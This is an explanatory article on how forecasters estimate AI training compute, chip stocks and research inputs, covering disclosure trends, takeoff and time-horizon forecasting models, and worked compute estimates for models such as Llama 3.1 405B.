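# Estimating training compute, deployment volume and research staff for AI forecasts

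## What are the main inputs to AI progress, and why are they only partly known?

Developers make modern AI models by running enormous amounts of arithmetic over large datasets. Forecasters usually start from three quantities that go into this process or come out of it. Compute is the computing power a developer uses to make and run its models. Research staff look for better methods, including ones that raise algorithmic efficiency, so that the same performance takes less compute. Deployment volume is how much people and firms use the finished systems, which can be counted in tokens, requests, users or copies running at once.

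Forecasters, regulators and safety researchers all need figures for training compute, deployment volume or research staff, but almost none of them can look the figures up. Forecasters need them to work out what has driven growth in AI capability and whether that driver can keep growing. Regulators need at least the figures for training compute, because the European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of training. In mid-2025 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, listed 33 models that it estimated to be at or above the threshold, and another 22 that it believed were below it but could not rule out. Safety researchers want to know how many copies of a system could run on a developer's chips, or how many people a fault would affect.

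### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding 2.5 to 4.1. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If all eight billion people alive each did one such sum every second, they would need about 83 million years to do that many. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations performed per second. The V100, an Nvidia chip in wide use around 2020, has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s.

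No large group of chips sustains its peak speed, because the arithmetic units often wait for data from memory or other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes to useful model arithmetic. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to filling gaps in its database of models, puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30 to 50%. At 30%, a V100 does 37.5 trillion useful operations a second.

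Developers own many kinds of chip, so estimators measure a fleet in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak FLOP/s. One H100 draws up to 700 watts. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world had more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, and they needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes.

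The H100e counts only peak arithmetic, but serving a model to users also depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes Epoch AI's attempt to measure the difference. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the peak 8-bit performance of all AI chips sold rose 2.6 times, while their estimated capacity for running AI agents rose 4.6 times (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1). The larger figure is calculated from hardware, and when Epoch AI checked the calculation against a real model, Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. If older chips fall short by a similar factor, this casts doubt on the level of capacity more than on its growth. Projections of how much AI work the world's chips can do will probably still be too low if they are based on H100e.

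Models process text in tokens, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes as small units of text, code or images. Many customers pay by the token. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so a 300-word letter is around 400 tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them, and at two bytes each they would fill most of a one-terabyte laptop drive. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their parts. A model that has 100 billion parameters but uses 10 billion for any one token has 10 billion active parameters, and the amount of arithmetic per token depends on the active parameters, not the total.

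Training sets a model's parameters, and inference runs the trained model to produce output, either for customers or for the company's own use. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Training takes about 6, because each pass through the model is followed by a backward pass, which takes twice as much computation, to work out how the parameters should change. A 500-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as 94 billion such answers.

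Training compute is the total FLOP spent on the training that produced one particular model. The final training run is the training that produced a released model, excluding earlier experiments and failed attempts. Research compute is much broader, covering experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and the final runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes a podcast in which Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained that developers run experiments to be sure of their algorithm before they bet on a long and costly run. Training compute and research compute are easy to confuse when outsiders know only a price. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. That figure covers one model and gives little indication of what Anthropic spent on research that year.

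### How the figures became scarce

Until early 2023, an outsider could often estimate a leading model's training compute from published figures with simple arithmetic. OpenAI reported in its 2020 paper that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The product of those two numbers, multiplied by 6, is about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. It said it planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. The report also describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The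 published graph gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so it shows the shape of the curve but not how many FLOP any model used.

Within weeks of GPT-4's release, *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) tried to reconstruct the model from published scaling rules, which relate a model's size to the data it needs. It estimated about 28 trillion training tokens under the rule that OpenAI had cited, and a "more realistic" 2 trillion, with 1.1 trillion parameters, if GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model. The data estimate thus changed by a factor of 14 depending on one unknown fact about the architecture.

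Some developers continued to disclose training compute after others had stopped. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies' average score on 100 indicators of openness rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Changes in method explain part of this swing. In 2024 the index team asked companies to submit reports, and several disclosed their training FLOP for the first time. In 2025 the team rewrote many indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. The decline is clearer at AI21 Labs, which disclosed training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but no longer disclosed it in 2025, although it was still among the three most open companies in the index. Training compute and usage were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

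Developers have recently disclosed somewhat more. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models before fine-tuning, from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured on a fixed body of its own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that developers typically guard such figures as trade secrets. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* the loss falls from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft followed with 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base on the same test data.

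Forecasters can infer less about inputs from a lower loss than it seems, because the improvement can come from more compute, more data or better methods, and OpenAI gave no figures that would separate them. The measure also leaves out everything that happens after the first stage of training. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph despite almost three years of progress between them.

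### Who publishes what

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its size is known, and developers often describe the training too. For example, OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight gpt-oss models has a section on architecture, data and training. But open weights do not guarantee openness about the rest. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 points out of 100 in the transparency index.

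Closed developers publish test results, prices and safety evaluations, but say little about what went into the model. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI's entry in the 2025 index, lists the top sources of public training data as "Not disclosed". The information developers do release is often hard to use without another estimate. For instance, Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, but converting that to an amount of compute requires an estimate for GPT-4, whose compute is unknown.

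Chip makers publish the speed of their products and their revenue, but often not how many chips they sold, so Epoch AI bases its estimates of the total stock of chips on financial reports and analysts' estimates. Cloud companies report capital spending each quarter, and Epoch AI tracks their data centres through satellite images and building permits. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Cloud companies rent chips to AI developers, however, so ownership figures don't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates for five developers, but a writer at Epoch AI said in an article on the same question that he had no great estimate for each of them.

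Companies must disclose their finances to sell shares to the public, so Anthropic's October 2026 filing revealed that it had spent $8.95 billion on compute in half a year. However, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* found no breakdown by chip type and no figure in gigawatts.

Research staff are the least systematically tracked input. The transparency index includes an indicator about how a developer organises its employees, and Epoch AI collects staffing figures company by company.

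### Four states of a number

Two similar-looking figures for training compute can deserve very different amounts of trust, so it helps to check which of four categories each one falls into.

A figure may be *reported*, meaning the developer states it. Inflection announced that it had trained Inflection-2 with 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI copied the figure into its database. A developer may still have counted differently or made a mistake.

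A *derived* number is calculated from figures that the developer reported. Nvidia reported that Nemotron-4 340B has 340 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion tokens, which gives a training compute of about 6 × 340 billion × 9 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so derived numbers are in some ways easier to check than reported ones.

Most numbers for closed models are estimated from indirect evidence. For GPT-4, Epoch AI used second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. It had even less evidence for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, so it inferred 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute was known. These estimates can sometimes be checked against one another. If Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, and at least the 10²⁵ FLOP of its weaker predecessor, then GPT-4 used at least 2.5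 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is slightly above Epoch AI's estimate. In other cases, the evidence indicates which model used more compute but not how much each used. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-4.5 very likely used more than GPT-5, though the exact numbers are uncertain.

Finally, a number may be *assumed*, because the calculation needs a value and nobody has evidence about this particular case. OpenAI wrote that it had trained iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 V100-days. To turn this into FLOP, Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit number format and a utilisation of 0.3:

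2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

At a utilisation of 0.5 the result would be 1.35 × 10²². As the example also shows, a single figure can combine reported inputs, here the chip-days, with assumed ones, here the utilisation. Epoch AI therefore grades its entries by how much the assumptions could affect them. It gives "confident" entries a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way, "likely" entries a factor of 10 and "speculative" entries a factor of 31. An estimate that assumes only the utilisation is still graded "confident", because the plausible range of utilisation is narrow. Epoch AI's example of a speculative entry is GPT-4.

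Researchers in other fields where disclosure is incomplete have developed similar schemes. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training AI models, sorts models into three classes: those with hardware or compute data good enough for a direct calculation, those with a known FLOP count that must be combined with an assumed hardware efficiency, and those with only a public parameter count. The first class includes both reported and directly calculated values. Separating the two is useful for forecasting because readers can see the inputs behind a calculated value but not those behind a bare reported total.

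Some models have no usable estimate of training compute. Epoch AI left the figure blank for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 because they use extra compute at inference, so their test scores are a poor guide to training compute. Epoch AI recorded only that both probably exceed 10²⁵ FLOP.

The closed frontier models of 2026 also appear to lack training-compute figures. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found none for any closed 2026 release in a sample of 62 systems that runs to 12 August. On 22 September, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A smaller estimate for some newer model may exist elsewhere. Epoch AI also reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a forecaster could multiply Grok 4's figure by five to get 2.5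 × 10²⁷ FLOP for mid-2026. That estimate assumes the growth continued, so it can't be used as evidence that it did.

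## How does a forecast separate dynamics, constraints and boundary conditions?

A small forecasting model can consist of a starting value, such as Grok 4's training compute, and a rule for change, such as multiplying by five every year. This model has no upper limit, so over a long enough period it gives absurd answers. Under this model, the largest training run in July 2035, ten years after Grok 4, would take 4.9 × 10³³ FLOP. Finishing that run within a year would require about 160 billion H100s at full speed, or 20 for every person alive.

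In mathematical modelling, dynamics are the rules for how quantities change over time. Constraints are limits that a quantity cannot exceed, such as the supply of chips or electric power. Boundary conditions are values that the model takes from outside instead of calculating.

Some outside values apply only at the start, and others apply throughout. In a model of a metal rod with a heater at one end, the rod's temperature at the outset is a starting value, or initial condition. The heater's temperature is imposed throughout, because it affects the rod at every moment. In an AI forecast, the number of chips in the world today is a starting value, while a table of expected spending for each year to 2030 is imposed throughout. The "five" in the Grok 4 calculation also applies throughout. It is a fixed number inside a rule, which modellers call a parameter.

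The effect of the rod's starting temperature gradually disappears, but an error in the starting value persists under exponential growth. If today's figure is double the true value, every later figure will also be double, at least until a constraint limits growth.

Boundary conditions, dynamics and constraints each need different evidence. Researchers can check a starting value by counting chips now, but they can check a growth rule only against history. To check a constraint, they need to know about factories and power grids, because a limit that nobody has reached yet does not show up in the growth figures.

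### A worked example: two developers' share of the world's chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) includes an illustration that is simple enough to work through in full. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's AI compute. Their compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did through 2025, while the world total triples. After *t* years their share is

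share = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

The share doubles in ln 2 / ln(4/3) = 0.693 / 0.288 = 2.4 years. It reaches 80% after two doublings, or 4.8 years.

Here the starting value is 20%, the growth factors of 4 and 3 are imposed throughout, and the dynamics are that both stocks keep multiplying by those factors. The constraint is that nobody can hold more than 100% of the world's compute. Without this constraint, the formula would reach 100% after 5.6 years and 133% a year later.

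The limit would probably bind sooner than that. At a share of ln 3 / ln 4, about 79%, the two developers would take all the compute that the world adds, and if they kept growing fourfold a year beyond that point, everyone else's total would have to shrink. It is therefore reasonable to expect that from a share of about 80%, the two developers could grow only about as fast as the world, which is threefold a year.

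If the share starts at 10% instead and nothing else changes, it needs three doublings to reach 80%, which takes 7.2 years. Each halving of the starting share delays the constraint by 2.4 years, during which fast growth continues. Epoch AI's own estimate for the two developers at the end of 2025 was 15 to 20%. At these growth rates, a share takes exactly one year to rise from 15% to 20%, so the date of the slowdown is uncertain by one year.

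A forecaster can't predict any of this from the developers' own growth record, because their compute quadruples every year until the bend whether they start from 10% or 20% of the world total. The forecaster also needs to know that total.

The growth factors matter even more than the starting value. If the world's compute grew 3.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the two developers would need 10.4 years to go from 20% to 80% of it. Epoch AI cautions that it has too little data to treat either growth rate as a stable trend.

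It is also uncertain what would happen at the bend. Epoch AI estimates that spending on chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, to sustain fourfold growth after that point. It considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. But demand from the two developers might raise the world's chip production before the bend. The example leaves out this effect because it treats the world's threefold growth as given. To include it, a modeller would have to replace that value with a rule for how production responds to demand.

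### Where real models put their parts

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) introduced the Full Takeoff Model, which estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive work to all of it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) traces how investment in AI affects the whole economy. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates when AI could take over first the coding and then the research at an AI company. All three models use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so each FLOP counts as two if algorithms become twice as efficient.

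Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is simpler and mostly extends current trends to the end of the decade. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast how many models will pass thresholds such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Forecast | Dynamics | Constraints | Given from outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson | Research spending improves chips and software; automation speeds up research | Cap on the share of the world's chips in one training run | Labour supply; growth of investment; compute needed for full automation |
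| *GATE* | Growth of the chip stock and of chip and software efficiency; choice of investment | Maximum efficiencies; heat | Starting stock of compute; compute needed for full automation |
| AI Futures model | Coding, experiments and research judgement improve software; better AI speeds up all three | Limits of intelligence | Yearly compute and staff; task length at which AI could replace coders |
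| *AI in 2030* | Constant exponential growth | Separate checks on power, chips, data and money | Growth rates |
| Kumar and Manning | Growth of total compute; fixed pattern of large and small models | Total training compute | Growth rate; share for training; share of the largest model |
| Epoch AI's model counts | Spending, cheaper chips and longer runs enlarge the largest run | Check on total power demand | Three investment scenarios |

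The modellers disagree most about how to treat investment. Davidson sets its growth rates outside the model, but they rise once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. He assumes that companies and governments "wake up" to AI's value at that point. The labour and capital in chip research then grow by 17% a year instead of about 4%, and the labour in software research by 25% instead of about 20%. The simulation determines when this change happens, but Davidson chose the faster rates, guided by cases such as American defence and space research after the Second World War. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short mathematical outline, also lists labour and general productivity as values set outside the model, which calculates capital, compute and automation step by step.

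*GATE* treats investment as part of the dynamics. An imaginary planner for the whole economy decides how much to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and other capital, to maximize the present value of all future consumption. If AI turns out to be more useful, the planner invests more, without the forecaster entering a new spending figure. The forecaster instead has to assume what the planner is trying to achieve and how well it can foresee the future. In the basic version the planner knows the future, and Epoch AI expects that investment would be more moderate if the planner were uncertain.

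For its model counts, Epoch AI set the cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 at $30 billion, $200 billion or $1 trillion, depending on the scenario. It then added up the electric power that all the projected training runs would need. The total was unreasonably high in the middle and upper scenarios, so the team lowered the investment figures. The power constraint therefore affects the forecast, but it does not appear in any equation, so nothing in the model prevents a user from raising the investment again.

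For a forecast of two or three years, it is probably safer to set investment outside the model, because companies announce their spending plans and construction takes time. That choice is harder to defend once AI itself adds noticeably to economic output, the period that Davidson's model and *GATE* were mainly built to study.

### Limits on chips

Modellers also treat the supply of chips in several ways. Davidson's model, for example, caps the share of all chips that a single training run can use. He guessed in 2023 that this share could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and that after "wake up" it would triple each year until it reached the cap. Growth then slows, as in the two-developer example. In a simplified version of his model, the effective compute of the largest run grows about fivefold a year at first, and about 2.5-fold a year once the share reaches the cap.

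Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. At those speeds, going from 20% to full automation takes about 8 years in the simplified version. In the full model, which has more bottlenecks, it takes about 12 years if only human investment drives progress, and 5 years if AI also speeds up the research. The seven-year difference comes entirely from the dynamics, because the starting point and the distance are the same in both cases.

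*GATE* has a brake instead of a sudden stop. The growth rate of chip efficiency, *H*, is multiplied by

(log *H*max − log *H*) / (log *H*max − log *H*₀)

where *H*₀ is the starting value and *H*max the physical maximum. The fraction is 1 at the start and 0 at the maximum. Halfway there, on a logarithmic scale, growth runs at half speed. Because the starting value is part of the formula, an error in it also changes how hard the brake works later on.

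*GATE* also caps usable compute at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, based on how much heat the Earth could get rid of. This cap is roughly 300 million times the peak output of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025, so it doesn't affect any forecast for the next few years. The extra cost of expanding quickly matters much sooner. Epoch AI assumes that costs rise more than quadratically with the pace of investment, because chip factories take years to build.

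The AI Futures model treats real-world constraints on chip production, energy and recruiting as boundary conditions, by slowing the growth in its yearly figures for compute and staff. It does not simulate chip production or the wider economy, so better AI cannot lead to more chips in the model. In 2025, the team lowered its projections for compute and staff, and this change alone pushed its forecast date for a superhuman coder about a year later.

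*AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will take 1,000 times as much compute as the largest at the time of writing. This projection can be checked against the limit set by the world's installed capacity. Epoch AI reported that one frontier training run used about 2.5% of that capacity, and projected that capacity would grow 2.3-fold a year, or 64-fold over five years. Unless runs become longer, one run would then need 1,000 / 64 × 2.5% = 39% of everything installed. That is possible, but the share could double only about once more before reaching the limit. If capacity triples each year, as the world total did in 2025, the run would need only 10%.

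Kumar and Manning project that total AI compute will grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, to training models for release. The combined training compute of these models can't exceed that amount. The size of the largest model depends on its share of the amount, which has varied widely. GPT-3 took 46% in 2020, while Google's Minerva took only 15% in 2022. When Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, they drew this share at random between 5% and 50%. They adjusted it for the forecast because they expected more developers to train at the largest scale.

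This share is hard to classify because it is set from outside the forecast but also limits how concentrated the industry can be. At most two developers can train a model of the largest size in a given year if the share is 0.5, and at most 20 can if it is 0.05. It is probably best to call the share a boundary condition, since nothing physical fixes it.

### Extrapolating results by date

A forecaster could ignore the inputs and extrapolate from past results. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from METR's finding that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If that trend continues, a forecaster can calculate when models will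 reach any given task length.

There is a good case for extrapolating the trend in models' measured performance, because outsiders can test finished models even though developers keep their inputs secret. The trend already includes the combined effect of chips, data, methods and staff, so a forecaster doesn't need to know how much each contributed. Extrapolating it also takes only two numbers, today's level and the doubling time. By contrast, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* has many parameters and acknowledges that only some are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

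Models based on inputs have also been badly wrong. With Davidson's settings, the Full Takeoff Model predicted artificial general intelligence (AI that can do practically all cognitive work) in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and the AI Futures team reports that updated inputs move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The reply is that a line drawn against the calendar takes for granted that the inputs will keep growing as they did. Whitfill and colleagues show what follows if they don't. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute too. Better algorithms are also harder to improve further. If the compute for experiments grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency settles into steady growth as well, and

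growth of time horizon = *γ* × (growth of training compute + (*λ*/*β*) × growth of experiment compute)

Here *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, *λ* is the return to experiments, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If training and experiments keep their shares of a developer's research compute, both terms grow at the same rate, and the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of research compute. At the old pace, the horizon would go from one hour to 128 hours in about four years, and at half that pace it would take about eight.

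In OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. On that path, models would handle month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slowdown.

Whitfill and colleagues' algebra is stronger than the evidence for their assumptions. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same training methods. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. That supports their first assumption, about training compute, but doesn't test whether algorithms improve in proportion to experiment compute. Neither does the record since 2019, when compute and time horizon both grew steadily.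 If skilled researchers matter more than experiments, a slowdown in compute alone would delay progress less than they calculate. They also assume there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more chips.

So the objection does not prove that progress will slow down. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that slower growth of inputs would bend the line down, while AI that speeds up AI research would bend it up.

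By the end of 2025, the slope of the time-horizon trend was in dispute. The time horizon had been doubling roughly every four months since 2024. One of the AI Futures forecasters suspected that the cause was a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. Developers cannot keep expanding it at that pace once it takes up most of their training compute. If he assumes a plain exponential trend and leaves his other settings unchanged, AI fully automates coding in 2034, or in 2030 if the four-month doubling continues. Forecasters can't tell which slope to use from the dates of past results alone, so they have to ask what developers did with their compute.

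Extrapolating by date is therefore reasonable for a year or two, while chips that developers have already ordered keep arriving. For longer periods, forecasters also need to project the inputs. Input-based models still extrapolate by date, since each extends a trend in spending, chips or compute. Epoch AI defends this on the grounds that a simple extrapolation made in 2020 would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 reasonably well. When forecasters extrapolate an input, they can compare the result with a known limit. They can see that a training run needing 39% of the world's installed chips is close to that limit, but they have no obvious ceiling for a time horizon of one month.

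## How is the training compute of a single model estimated?

Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute in one of three ways, depending on what outsiders know about the model. If the developer gave the model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch AI calculates the number of operations from those figures. If there is evidence about which chips the developer used and for how long, it estimates how many operations those chips could have performed in that time. If neither is available, it compares the model's test scores with those of models whose training compute is known.

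### Counting the operations

For a language model, the count is

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of tokens that the model processes in training. Repeats count, so a developer who goes through 5 trillion tokens three times has a *D* of 15 trillion.

The 6 consists of 2 FLOP per parameter for the forward pass, which produces the prediction, and 4 for the backward pass. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. The backward pass needs two such calculations for each parameter, one to find how much the parameter contributed to the error and one to find how much of the error to pass back to the previous layer.

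The formula is only an approximation. Epoch AI gives the example of the original transformer, the 2017 translation model whose basic design most language models still follow. Adding up its operations layer by layer gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for training on 7.5 billion tokens. The formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, almost 40% more, because about 60 million of the model's 213 million parameters are in lookup tables, which the model reads without doing any arithmetic.

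In today's large models these tables are a tiny share of the total, and the formula is more likely to be too low. It leaves out most of the work of attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the other tokens in the same passage. The comparisons take arithmetic but involve no parameters. In a forward pass they add roughly

4 × layers × passage length × width

Attention adds about 4 × layers × width × passage length in tokens to the forward pass's FLOP per token, where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent one token. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, and Meta trained it mostly on passages of 8,192 tokens. Attention therefore adds 6.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, or 2.0 × 10¹¹ with the backward pass, which is 8% on top of the 2.4 × 10¹² that the parameters account for.

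The share is larger for smaller models. The same calculation gives 27% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which helps explain why published compute figures for it differ. *UberWeb* (2026), which compares open models by training compute, uses the simple formula and gets 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a study of how to train families of models predictably, lists 9.5 × 10²³ for the same number of tokens. Longer passages raise the share even more. If Meta had trained the 405B model entirely on passages of 131,072 tokens, attention would have taken more arithmetic than the parameters.

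### Working from the hardware

The second method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Epoch AI estimated ImageGPT's training compute at 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP by multiplying 2,500 V100-days by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 0.3. It prefers to count operations when it can, because developers rarely publish their utilisation.

However, utilisation is often the smallest source of uncertainty. Its usual range of 30 to 50% leaves the estimate uncertain by a factor of only 1.7. The range depends on the chips. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15 to 35% for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. They based their calculations on Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips.

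The peak speed depends on the number format. According to Nvidia, an H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. An estimator who doesn't know the format can therefore be wrong by a factor of two. The error can be larger for older chips. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for a week on one V100, according to its developers, who did not give the format. Epoch AI estimates that the choice of format could change the answer by a factor of four.

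Counting operations avoids this problem, because Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. But two training runs with the same FLOP can therefore take very different amounts of chip time. Estimators also need to check how a source defines an operation, because some count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one. Epoch AI doubles those sources' figures.

The number of chips used to train a model is hard to establish from outside, even when the building is visible. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in a cluster of 24,000 chips, but its paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports that the training used at most 16,000 of them. Someone who measured the cluster from satellite images and assumed that every chip was in use would have overestimated the compute by 50%.

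If a developer reveals only what a training run cost, an estimator can convert that cost into chip time and then into FLOP. For example, at $2 an hour, $30 million would buy 15 million H100-hours, which amount to 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 35% utilisation. Epoch AI used Anthropic's comments that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of that ninefold range is probably due to the imprecision of "a few tens".

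### Inferring compute from test scores

When a developer reveals neither a model's design nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI estimates the training compute from the model's test scores, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher. It collects the scores of many models of known compute, such as Llama 3 and Nemotron-4, and fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute for each test. It then uses each curve to convert the model's score on that test into a compute estimate. The final estimate is the median across all the tests.

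Scores on tests that the best models have nearly mastered are weak evidence of those models' training compute, because scores rise slowly near the top of the curve. On an imaginary test, models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP score 50%, those trained with 10²⁵ score 73%, and those trained with 10²⁶ score 88%. A rise from 49% to 51% on this test corresponds to 1.2 times as much compute, while a rise from 94% to 96% corresponds to 2.7 times as much. A difference of two percentage points can easily come from the wording of the questions or from a few test items in the training data.

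Epoch AI tested the method on models whose training compute is known, leaving out one at a time and estimating its compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error it lists was for DeepSeek-V2. The method estimated 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the model's scores, but training took 1.0 × 10²⁴.

The method estimates how much compute a typical reference model would have needed to reach the same scores, so it overestimates the compute used by a developer with better data or algorithms. To reduce this error, Epoch AI uses only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It didn't apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, because algorithms had improved since the reference models came out and the result would probably have been too high. The estimates aren't evidence of how compute affects scores, because the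 method already assumes a relationship between the two.

### Three estimates for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for outsiders to try all three methods on it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the size and the number of training tokens, so the count is

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The paper also reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP directly, but Meta probably used the same formula, so the match is weak evidence that the figure is right.

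The hardware provides a more independent check. Meta's model card, a summary sheet that it published with the model, gives 30.84 million H100-hours. At full speed, these would yield

30.84 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, utilisation was 35%. Someone who knew only the H100-hours and assumed the usual utilisation of 30 to 50% would have estimated 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

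But Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports higher utilisation than 35%, with 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips and 38% for training on very long passages.

Interruptions probably explain part of the gap. Meta recorded 466 of them in 54 days, many due to faulty chips, and says that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. The reported utilisation covers only the time when the chips were training, whereas the H100-hours may include the time lost. If the chips trained for 90% of the time, a utilisation of 41% during training would average 37% over the whole period.

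Attention could explain the rest. Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for training this model on one passage of 8,192 tokens, which is 9% more than the formula's 1.99 × 10¹⁶ and close to the 8% difference calculated above. If Meta included attention when it measured utilisation, then leaving it out lowers utilisation from 37% to 34%, almost exactly what the H100-hours imply.

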